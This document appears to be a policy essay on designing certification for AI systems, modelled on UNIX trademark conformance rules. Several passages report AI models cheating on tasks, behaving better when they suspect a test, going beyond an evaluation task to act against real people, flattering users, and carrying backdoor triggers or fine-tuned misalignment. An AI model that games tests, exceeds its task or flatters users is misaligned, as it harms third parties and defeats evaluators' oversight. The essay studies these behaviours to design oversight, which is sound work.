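In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice describes a quick experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

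The researcher calls the result very tentative. They chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, so the effect may be smaller with other wording. But the same model also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a trap. Its 4.1% rate in Gray Swan's tests may therefore understate its rate in everyday work.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about persistence might push past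 a warning that it would respect in real work.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the true objective and naming a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's finding, since a line about measuring agent behaviour comes close to naming the objective.

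In the most serious case, a model mistook real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

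Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a test therefore does not fully explain what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

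A certifier could adopt that as a rule. It could count every failure, whether or not the model suspected a test, and give less weight to passes where the model suspected one. Developers could object, with some support from Hsu and Arnesen, that this would penalise models that behave better in real use than in tests. The certifier could let a developer answer a failure with evidence from comparable real use, as long as someone independent chose the cases.

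*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested. Since two organisations that know these models well disagree, an outside certifier with only a test log would have little chance of settling the question.

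### Secret and rotated tests

A certification authority can keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly, which works fairly well against leaks and against training on particular questions. It can also publish a practice set of the same difficulty and compare a model's scores on the practice set and the secret test. A model that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it or on something very similar.

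When tests are secret, developers can no longer examine the ones that decide certification. UNIX suppliers have exposed many faulty tests, but a developer that fails a secret test has to trust that the authority's questions and marking were fair. The authority could show disputed cases to an appeal panel, and publish each test set with its full results after retiring it. Outsiders could then check old decisions, though they couldn't reproduce current ones. Rates from different years would also be harder to compare, because the questions would have changed.

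Test questions are hard to keep secret when the developer runs the model on its own computers, since every question passes through them. The authority would have to run the model itself or have a contract that bars the developer from reading or keeping the questions. The Open Group avoids this problem by letting suppliers test their own products, which would no longer be possible if the questions were secret.

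Keeping a test secret also does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. A model that has never seen the test can still notice that an email sounds invented or that a company's files contain only what the scenario requires.

### Checks on the model's internals

Researchers can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, as Anthropic does for its system cards. They can also suppress the internal activity associated with being in a test, then repeat the test to see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some cases. This kind of experiment addresses cheema's complaint because it measures the direction and size of the effect.

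Only someone with access to the model's internals can suppress its awareness of a test, and the tools have to be adapted to each model. Researchers can't be sure that they have suppressed only that awareness. Two laboratories with different tools could reach different verdicts on the same model, whereas they should agree when checking for `EEXIST`. At present these checks are better used as a reason to doubt a clean result than as a requirement with a pass mark.

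### Tests that look like real use

If a model could not tell a test from real work, recognising the test would no longer bias the result. Replaying past conversations nearly achieves this for chatbots, but testing an agent requires a realistic environment for it to act in.

In the AISI incident, agents had been given internet access to match what a real attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after some of the agents acted against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of each run. These changes make the tests safer, but restricting internet access could also make the tests easier to recognise.

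More realistic tests are also harder to repeat. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added emissions tests on public roads, where traffic and weather differ on every drive. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. An AI scheme might also have to accept a looser limit to make its tests more realistic.

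Tests may not need to be perfectly realistic if a model suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, and becomes more careful when it does. Its good behaviour in tests should then carry over to real use. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, so a certifier would first have to establish how each model behaves when it suspects a test.

### Monitoring after release

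Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and records of real use could similarly expose an AI system that performs better in testing than in use. The developer would count the failures its customers encounter, and the authority would compare that failure rate with the rate in testing. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track this gap directly. A certificate could report the gap next to the test result.

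Monitoring finds some failures only after they have harmed someone, so it cannot replace testing for the worst dangers. It also depends on noticing the failures. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than expected.

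The records are also private, because they contain customers' conversations and files. Outsiders could not repeat the count, and a developer that counted alone would have a reason to miss failures. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the developer, with deep and lasting access. If a model might try to undermine its developer's control, the evaluators would check its test results and also whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether the model ever attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone would notice reasoning that led to it.

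Embedded evaluators could examine many things that a public test cannot. But readers of their report would have to trust their competence and independence, whereas anyone with a UNIX system and the test suite can rerun the tests. The authority would have to partly compensate for this by rotating the evaluators, paying them from a fund the developer does not control, and having a second team re-examine a sample of their work.

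## The configuration that was tested and the product people use

A test result applies to the product the supplier ran, with the settings it had at the time. Customers may use other settings, another machine or a later version. The UNIX scheme requires the supplier to record exactly what it tested, and has rules for what happens when the product changes. The requirement and the rules are both harder to apply to an AI system, because it has more parts that affect its behaviour and its developer changes it more often.

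### What a Conformance Statement fixes

A Conformance Statement is a completed questionnaire. Under The Open Group's 1998 licence, it must give:

- the exact identity of the product, and the hardware and system software on which the supplier guarantees conformance
- what the product does where the specification makes a feature optional or lets a limit vary
- the configuration the supplier tested, including how it compiled and installed the software
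- the number and expiry date of any temporary waiver

The Open Group's *Conformance Statements* (2002) requires the conformance statement for a product that communicates over a network to also describe the systems at the other end of the connection. If a supplier's change to the product affects the statement, the supplier must submit an amendment, which The Open Group reviews before publication.

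A certification can apply to a very specific configuration. In The Open Group's list of statements, one entry for IBM's AIX 5.2 applies only with three fixes, listed by number. A customer with the right version but without those fixes did not have the certified configuration.

### New products, families and later releases

A supplier can rename a certified product without new tests if it confirms in writing that nothing material has changed. But The Open Group treats recompilation itself as a material change, so the same source code compiled for a different type of processor is a new product and needs a full set of tests. This is sensible because a compiler can introduce faults, and code that works on one processor may depend on details that differ on another. Apple therefore had two entries for macOS 26, one for Macs with Apple's own chips and one for Macs with Intel processors.

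The Open Group's *Third-Party Products and Binary-Compatible Families* (2002) lets a supplier use one test report for a *binary-compatible family*, a series of machines that can run the same compiled program, instead of testing every model. The supplier can add machines to the family later. AIX's UNIX V7 entry, for example, covers a class of systems with POWER processors. The Open Group does not strictly define binary compatibility, because compatibility depends on the processor design, but its auditors may ask for a demonstration on any suitably configured machine in the family.

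Entries such as AIX's can include the words "or later" because the licence requires the supplier to check every change, including bug fixes, for its effect on conformance. IBM can do this fairly well because its engineers know which lines of code they changed and can rerun the test suites before each release.

Certification lasts twelve months. By renewing, the supplier confirms that the product still conforms and commits to supporting it for another period. According to The Open Group's guide to UNIX V7, the supplier has to test again only if the certification authority knows of a problem that requires it. If the supplier has changed the product, the authority may ask for some new tests or, for a large change, a full certification. Since the supplier can also keep renewing against an old specification, a certificate renewed this year may rest on tests from many years ago.

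### The macOS 15 case

The Open Group registered macOS 15.0 under UNIX 03 in September 2024. Early in 2025, Holwerda quoted Apple's Conformance Statements at length on the technology site OSnews. The statements describe a Mac set up very differently from the ones most customers use.

| A normal Mac | The Mac that Apple tested |
|---|---|
| System Integrity Protection stops even privileged programs from modifying system files | Protection disabled |
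| No root user | Root user enabled |
| Timers due within five seconds of each other may go off together, to save work | Each timer kept separate |
| The system is slow to update the record of when a program last read a file | Record updated strictly |
| "Report" and "report" are the same file name | Disk formatted to treat them as different names |
| The search service Spotlight indexes files in the background | Spotlight switched off |

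Apple also copied six programs from UUCP, an old system for transferring files between UNIX machines, out of the protected system folders so it could change their permissions. Four temporary waivers also applied. Holwerda could not read them and thought only registered, paying customers could.

He called the certification "a lie" because of these changes. He compared this with AIX, for which IBM's UNIX V7 statement listed one change, reducing the maximum number of network connections that can wait for a program to handle them from 1,024 to 5. So AIX does not fully conform as shipped either, and a busy web server would probably work better with IBM's default. But a customer can make IBM's change with one command, whereas a Mac owner would have to reinstall the system to change how the disk treats file names.

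Apple may have needed some of its changes only to let the test programs work. It disabled System Integrity Protection to run one of the test suites, and an ordinary application might get the same results with the protection on. Other changes clearly affect applications. If a program on a normal Mac calls `open()` with `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL` to create a file called "Report" on a disk that already contains "report", the call fails with `EEXIST`. Under the UNIX specification these are different names, so the call should succeed. In its statement, Apple tells users always to choose the case-sensitive format for conforming behaviour.

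In the comments, some readers defended Apple. One argued that certification requires only that features can be switched on. Another thought most of the defaults were good for users, since memory cards and USB drives usually ignore capitalisation in file names too. The licence supports the first argument, because it does not require the default settings to conform. A supplier may use the mark if a conforming configuration is available, or if it has announced one for release within the next six months, and it must deliver that configuration to a customer who orders it. The POSIX standard likewise allows extensions that change standard behaviour, as long as the documentation describes an environment in which programs get the standard behaviour.

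"A lie" is therefore too strong, because Apple published the changes and appears to have followed the rules. A more serious problem is that buyers can easily misunderstand the mark. Someone who sees "UNIX 03" probably won't read an appendix to learn that the Mac was certified with one of its main security features turned off.

The configuration tested for macOS 26 also seems to have had System Integrity Protection disabled. In a Hacker News discussion that followed a comment by the user timeon, someone quoted what he presented as Apple's statement for that version, which listed disabling the protection as part of the configuration. Another user replied that this was still the same operating system in "a different trust configuration". The code is the same, but that is little help to a customer who wants both conformance and protection.

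Other certificates are more explicit. The *Common Criteria Certificate* for macOS 26, a security certificate from the US government's National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), states that it applies only to the specific version and release "in its evaluated configuration". An AI certificate should carry a similar sentence and link to a plain description of the tested settings.

### Why an AI certificate should cover the default

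For AI, making a conforming configuration available would not be enough. A developer could certify a coding agent that asks the user before it deletes anything, and then ship it with that confirmation step turned off. Even when the default is cautious, users often want fewer interruptions. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has offered a `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option that turns off its requests for approval.

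An AI certificate should therefore cover the default settings and any others that customers can choose while the product carries the mark. Customers could still choose settings outside the certified range, but the product should then show that the certificate no longer applies. This would accommodate users with unusual needs, such as security researchers who have to work with malicious code.

The certifier would have to limit the number of settings. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, far too many to test each one fully. Software testers often test just enough combinations to cover every pairing of two settings, which here takes six if they are well chosen. These tests would catch a failure that needs one tool switched on and one filter switched off, but they could miss a failure that depends on three settings.

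### What identifies an AI system

The name of a model does not identify what a customer is using. A Conformance Statement for an AI system would need at least the following:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produced | A digital fingerprint of the files |
| Serving software and hardware | Software versions, types of chip and the precision of the numbers |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | The full text |
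| Tools | What the model can call, and which files, accounts and websites it can reach |
| Safeguards | Each filter or monitoring model, with its version and the score at which it intervenes |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model chooses words, and how long it may reason before answering |

A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. Anyone can check the fingerprint of weights they have downloaded, but customers of a closed model never receive the file, so the certification authority would have to make unannounced checks on the developer's servers on their behalf.

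Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show why the weights alone are not enough to identify a certified product. They are the same model, but Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A certifier should treat them as separate products. If Fable refused every request for help with a biological weapon, the refusals might come from its filters, so they would be weak evidence about how Mythos would respond.

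Results on other requirements might carry over. If Mythos never altered files outside a named folder, Fable probably would not either, though a filter that interrupted a task halfway could leave files in an unexpected state. In the public evidence, the figures on how often the model suspects a test came from Mythos, while peralice's experiment on cheating used Fable. Combining them is reasonable, but a certificate that did so should state that it assumes results from one product apply to the other.

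Some influences on an AI system's behavior can't be recorded in advance. An agent that searches the web reads pages that change every day, and some may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The Open Group can ask a supplier to describe the machine at the other end of a test connection, but no developer can describe the whole web, so the certificate would have to state which sites and types of attack the tests included.

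### Changes that leave the weights alone

Just as Apple has separate registrations for Intel and Apple chips, AI developers run the same model on several kinds of chip. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and at its peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved the compiler for Google's chips and could cause the software to overlook the most likely next word. Anthropic had not changed the models' weights, and its usual evaluations did not catch the problems users were reporting.

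Another common change is *quantisation*, which reduces the precision of the weights to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker could prepare a model that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after quantisation. Ordinary quantisation usually does much less harm, but a certifier who tests the full-precision version still cannot assume that the result holds for the smaller one.

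System prompts are even easier to change. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed an update to software that fed instructions to the model. It said the update was active for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model. A certificate for the model's weights would have remained valid throughout.

Even a system that nobody has changed may not give repeatable results. The Open Group's *Product Standards* (2002) requires the same stimulus to produce the same well-defined result on every conforming system. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with settings that should remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processed requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changed how numbers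 were rounded. After the company rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewrite made the model slower, so most developers will probably not use it for ordinary customers. Auditors would therefore have to check that repeated tests gave similar failure rates rather than identical logs.

### What a little extra training can do

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to about 30%. They also removed most of its safeguards, for less than 20 cents, by fine-tuning it on just ten examples written for that purpose.

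In February 2025, Betley and colleagues described an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned; for example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it depended on what the examples implied about the assistant and not only on the code.

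In one variation, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A certifier who did not know the phrase would have seen almost no misalignment.

Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in much smaller models by training them on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were often enough to restore normal behaviour. Small amounts of training can also make a model safer in many situations, as Anthropic found when it trained Claude to advise users on ethical dilemmas. These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may be more stable. But a certifier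 can't use the amount of extra training to judge how much a model's behaviour has changed.

Developers can also cause unwanted changes in their own products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It praised poor ideas and could encourage anger or impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and then it restored the previous version of the model. The model was called GPT-4o throughout.

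OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. A certification rule that only required the developer to rerun its existing tests would therefore have allowed the update. After a change to the weights, testers also need time to look for kinds of failure that the old tests did not cover.

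### When a change should require new tests

The FIDO Alliance certifies products for logging in without passwords. Its trademark licence (FIDO Alliance, 2018) identifies a certified product by its underlying code and hardware. If these change materially, for example because the company adds a module, the result is a new product even if the version number stays the same. Under that rule, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have needed its own certificate.

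The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment only after a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial.

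The EU's approach avoids repeating an assessment for every minor correction, but it's hard to apply to a language model because a developer may need to test a new version thoroughly to find out whether the change affected compliance. The UNIX rule on recompilation is simpler, because the supplier has to test again whether or not it expects a difference. Even a planned change can have unintended effects, such as the flattery that resulted from OpenAI's April update.

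The European Commission uses a different threshold for general-purpose models. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Betley's 6,000 examples would fall far below this. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would total 6 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 10 trillion or more that developers use to train a large model. The Commission's threshold may work well for deciding who has legal duties, but it is a poor test of whether a model still behaves as certified.

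A certification scheme for AI could match the amount of testing to the part that changed:

- For a new name, the developer confirms in writing that nothing else has changed.
- For new chips, serving software or number precision, it compares the old and new versions on the same random sample of tasks.
- For a new system prompt, tool or safeguard, it reruns the tests for every requirement that the change could affect, and a sample of the others.
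- For new weights, it repeats the full set of tests and gives independent testers time to look for new failures.

The comparison between versions needs a large sample. If the certified version fails in 0.1% of tasks and the new one in 0.2%, the developer would need about 18,500 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At one cent per trial, this would cost $370 in total, which is too little to justify skipping the comparison for a chatbot. Trials of agents cost more.

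The time certification takes is a greater difficulty. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. UNIX certification can require an audit of 25 working days. If each update had needed an audit that long, the audits would have taken 125 working days, about half the working year. Developers would object, sometimes rightly, that certification was keeping improvements from customers.

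Dated versions would solve part of this problem. Developers already let business customers choose a fixed version of some models instead of the newest. A certificate could apply to the fixed version, and customers who wanted the latest one could use it without the mark. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception, so that if someone discovers a way around a filter, the developer can block it the same day and submit the test results afterwards.

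The words "or later" in a certificate should not cover new versions of an AI model's weights, because a developer can't yet trace the effects of changing the weights the way IBM can trace the effects of changing its code.

### Open-weight models that others alter

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't control the system prompt, filters or tools that others use with it, and can't stop them from training it further. People can also easily remove safeguards built into the weights. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues largely disabled refusals in 13 open chat models by erasing a single pattern from each model's internal activity.

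Under the 1998 UNIX licence, a company that changes a certified product for resale in a way that affects conformance may not use the mark unless it registers the altered version. The original supplier must make reasonable efforts to warn companies that may be misusing the mark, but does not have to certify their work.

The developer of an open-weight model could hold a certificate for the original files, identified by their fingerprint. A company that fine-tuned the model would need a new certificate for its version. A company that offered the original model as an online service could hold a certificate for the complete service, including its filters and tools. UNIX suppliers can already certify products that include another company's software, provided they accept the same obligations as if they sold the whole product themselves.

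A service's certificate would then depend on the model's. Similarly, under the UNIX licence, a supplier that relies on another company's registration loses its own if the other ends. For AI, this would protect customers if researchers found a serious fault in the weights, but it could also hurt a hosting company that had done nothing wrong. The authority could give the company a short period to show that its own safeguards protected customers from the fault.

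Nobody would hold a certificate for a copy of the model that someone alters and runs privately. A trademark scheme has no power over that person, because they don't need the mark. Tests of the original model's refusals are therefore almost irrelevant if the main worry is that criminals will remove the safeguards.

The developer could instead seek a certificate for what the model cannot do even after someone tries to retrain it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model still did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. A certifier could require the same kind of test from an independent laboratory, with stated limits on data and computing power. The certificate would need an expiry date, because training methods improve and the same data and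 computing power may be enough to reach the threshold a year later.

Removing dangerous material before training may make such a result easier to achieve. Also in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so the protection would be much weaker if someone connected them to a search engine.

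## What the trademark licence obliges a supplier to do

The UNIX test suites check only part of the specification, and a pass applies only to the configuration the supplier tested. The trademark licence partly makes up for this by requiring the supplier to warrant that its product meets the specification, including requirements that no test covers, and to deal with any failure it learns of later.

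### A promise that goes beyond the tests

According to X/Open's *X Open Delivers UNIX Branding, Inviting Vendors to License UNIX Trademark* (1995), the supplier promises that its product conforms, that it will continue to conform, and that the supplier will correct any failure within an agreed time. The Open Group now lists a fourth promise, that the product meets all testing requirements.

In the January 1998 licence, the supplier warrants to The Open Group that its Conformance Statement is correct and complete.

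Suppose a system's `open()` function passes every test, but a customer's engineer later shows that two threads can both create the same lock file. The supplier has broken its promise even though no test failed, and it cannot defend itself by saying that The Open Group audited the test results and found nothing wrong.

A company can warrant something it cannot prove. A carmaker that guarantees its engines for five years expects most of them to last that long and agrees to pay for repairing the rest.

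The Open Group seems to use the same licence for UNIX today. Its fee schedule names the January 1998 text as the governing agreement, and its 2015 guide refers suppliers to the Open Brand licence. An OpenServer certificate with a 2025 copyright date still carries the name of X/Open Company Limited, the subsidiary that signs the UNIX licences. The Open Group can amend the schedules on fees and testing, so some details have probably changed.

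Other programmes use a newer form of the licence. The Open Group's *Open Trusted Technology Provider™ Standard (O-TTPS) Trademark License Agreement* (2022) names the parent company as licensor and applies the mark to a defined "Scope of Certification" within an organisation instead of to a single product.

### What the supplier must do about a failure

The supplier's duties begin when it learns of a failure, whether from its own tests, a customer or The Open Group. It must promptly tell The Open Group what is wrong and what it plans to do. It then has three options:

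- stop using the mark on the product within 90 days
- correct the failure and make the correction available to customers within 180 days
- if the failure is minor, apply within 30 days for a temporary waiver or an Interpretation

If The Open Group considers the supplier's plan inadequate, it can order the supplier to correct the failure within 90 days or stop using the mark. A formal appeal extends the deadline to 120 days.

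These deadlines are generous. Apple released a fix for Shellshock five days after the flaw became public in September 2014. If the flaw violated the UNIX specification, the licence would have given Apple until the following March to fix it. Apple probably hurried because of the danger and the publicity, and the UNIX mark had little to do with it.

The supplier can put off correction and withdrawal as long as a failure does not materially affect the product's actual use. In return, it must let The Open Group review the evidence and inspect the product, and must tell each customer that they can refer the question to The Open Group. This is reasonable for, say, a wrong error code that no program checks.

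The same exception would be dangerous in an AI licence. A chatbot that very occasionally gave useful help with a biological weapon would work normally for nearly every customer, so its developer could argue that the failure did not affect actual use. The licence should instead consider how much harm a failure could do to anyone, including people who never use the system.

The Open Group can ask for evidence of conformance at any time. If the supplier does not provide it within 45 days, The Open Group can pay for an auditor to test the product and inspect the original logs at the supplier's premises. The supplier must keep its test records for as long as it uses the mark and for a year afterwards. An AI certifier would need to see more evidence than this, and to see it sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using "deep, secure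 access to non-public information".

A supplier that has to give up the mark must remove it from the product and from sales literature, and try to recall marked goods from retailers. It does not have to recall anything from final customers.

A supplier can also withdraw a product at any time without charge, and the licence treats a failure to renew as a voluntary removal rather than a breach. When a product disappears from the register, as macOS did this autumn, outsiders cannot tell whether the supplier lost interest or did not want to fix a fault. An AI register should therefore keep withdrawn products listed, with the date of withdrawal and any unresolved complaints.

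### Who can enforce the promise

The Open Group's *The Open Brand* tells buyers that a certified product "is guaranteed to remain conformant". The supplier, not The Open Group, gives this guarantee. As the group's *Practical Guide to the Open Brand* (2002) explains, "the buying relationship is between the supplier and the buyer".

| Party | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The Open Group | Demand evidence, inspect the product and withdraw the name |
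| Buyer | Read the Conformance Statement and any waivers, ask The Open Group whether a failure is material, and enforce its own purchase contract |
| Supplier | Appeal, go to court or leave the scheme |
| Anyone else | Report a failure, and ask whether The Open Group has ordered the supplier to correct one |

If a tender required a UNIX 03 system and the supplier delivered one that does not conform, the buyer can claim for breach of the purchase contract. If that contract never mentioned the standard, the buyer may have little to enforce, because the buyer is not a party to the trademark licence. English law, which governs the licence, sometimes lets outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, but a buyer could not count on this.

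The Open Group's main power is to withdraw the supplier's right to use the UNIX name. The licence does not allow The Open Group to stop the supplier from selling the product or to make the supplier compensate a buyer.

The licence also requires the supplier to *indemnify* The Open Group, which means covering certain claims made against it. These include claims arising from the supply or use of a certified product, and from a decision to refuse or withdraw the mark. If a company lost data because of a fault in a certified system and sued The Open Group for certifying it, the supplier would have to pay, as far as the law allows.

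Without some protection from lawsuits, few organisations would want to be certifiers. The Open Group's fee schedule, last reformatted in 2003, sets the annual charge for the UNIX mark at $25,000 to $110,000, depending on how many units the supplier ships. One large lawsuit could easily cost more than all the fees a supplier pays in many years. But under a full indemnity, a careless certifier risks little except its reputation. An AI scheme could protect the certifier from claims over honest mistakes but leave it liable for negligence.

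### Trademarks and certification marks

In American law, an ordinary trademark identifies who is responsible for a product. The owner is largely free to choose which companies it licenses the mark to, but it must control the quality of what they sell under the mark or risk losing its rights.

A *certification mark* instead tells buyers that a product has certain characteristics, such as a particular origin, material or quality. A familiar example is the UL safety mark on electrical goods. The owner sets the standard, and other companies use the mark. A competitor can seek to have the mark cancelled if the owner does any of the following:

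- fails to control how companies use it
- makes or sells the kind of goods it certifies
- allows its use for purposes other than certification
- discriminates against a producer that meets the standard

The Open Group appears to hold UNIX as an ordinary trademark, although the mark works much like a certification mark. The 1998 licence lists both American registrations of the word in class 9, which includes computers and software, whereas the United States puts certification marks for goods in a separate class A. The Open Group describes the programme as open to any conforming product. Trademark law does not require this of the owner of an ordinary mark, though competition law might.

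A certification mark would suit AI better than an ordinary trademark. If a group of leading developers controlled an ordinary trademark, it could refuse a licence to a new rival whose model met the standard. The owner of a certification mark could lose the mark for such a refusal. A developer also could not own a certification mark and award it to its own models.

An AI mark would need a distinctive name. An invented word such as UNIX is easier to protect than a description. Registering "Safe AI" as a mark would not stop other developers from describing their products as safe, so buyers could easily confuse certified systems with uncertified ones.

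### Apple's dispute with The Open Group

Even an invented word can become *generic*, meaning that people use it as the ordinary name for a type of product, and the owner then loses the trademark. The Open Group warns its licensees that this happened to aspirin and escalator in the United States. Apple argued that it had also happened to UNIX.

Apple released Mac OS X in 2001 and advertised its UNIX origins without a licence. The Open Group sued in a federal court in California around the end of that year. Apple countersued to have the trademark declared invalid, arguing that the word had become generic. By June 2003, according to MacTech's *apple being sued over unix trademark* (2003), months of mediation had failed and the companies were seeking a trial date in February. The Mac Observer's *More On Apple vs. The Open Group In Use Of "Unix"* later reported that the judge had granted a year's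 extension and that the fee for using the name was $100,000 a year.

The Open Group registered Apple's Mac OS X 10.5 under UNIX 03 in October 2007. Terry Lambert, who led the engineering work, later wrote that Apple certified the system to get out of a $200 million lawsuit. No court decided whether "UNIX" had become a generic term.

Apple had to change Mac OS X to earn the mark. Apple's *UNIX 03 Conformance Release Notes* describe new behaviour in about two dozen commands. For example, many people typed `ps -aux` to list all the programs running on a computer, but in Mac OS X 10.5 that command looked for programs belonging to a user called "x". Apple let users switch many commands back to their old behaviour.

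The Open Group had leverage over Apple because Apple wanted to use the word "UNIX" in its advertising. Apple kept selling Macs throughout the dispute, and it could have avoided certification by describing its system another way.

The Open Group has had to defend the mark against others too. Finnegan, the law firm that represented X/Open, describes a decade-long dispute in which Wayne Gray accused X/Open of fraudulently claiming to own UNIX. X/Open won in the trial court and on appeal. A new AI certifier would also need money for lawyers, perhaps before its mark had earned much.

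### Linux without the mark

Linux behaves much like UNIX, but very few Linux distributions have ever carried the UNIX trademark. Volunteers and companies release new versions often and give many of them away, so the certification fees and repeated tests are hard to justify. Apple notes that none of the free-software projects it took code from, including FreeBSD, had the resources for formal certification.

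Linux became widely used without a certificate. It runs most cloud servers, forms the core of Android, and since November 2017 has run every machine on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. Programmers who wanted their software to run on Linux could test it there directly, often for free.

An AI developer could likewise ignore a voluntary mark and still sell its product, because the mark restricts only the use of a word. It could instead publish its own test results, hire a laboratory to check them and rely on its reputation.

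### Which companies seek a voluntary seal

The value of an optional mark depends partly on who applies for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied this using seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied mainly on sites' own reports about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year.

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

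> P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman checked about half a million of the most popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a different email address to see how much junk mail followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared sites with and without a TRUSTe seal, and sites with and without a privacy seal from its competitor BBBOnLine.

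| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so the seal should have made visitors slightly more suspicious. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

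The seal also seems to have attracted worse sites over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had no data on how the early members behaved in 1998, so he judged them by their later behaviour.

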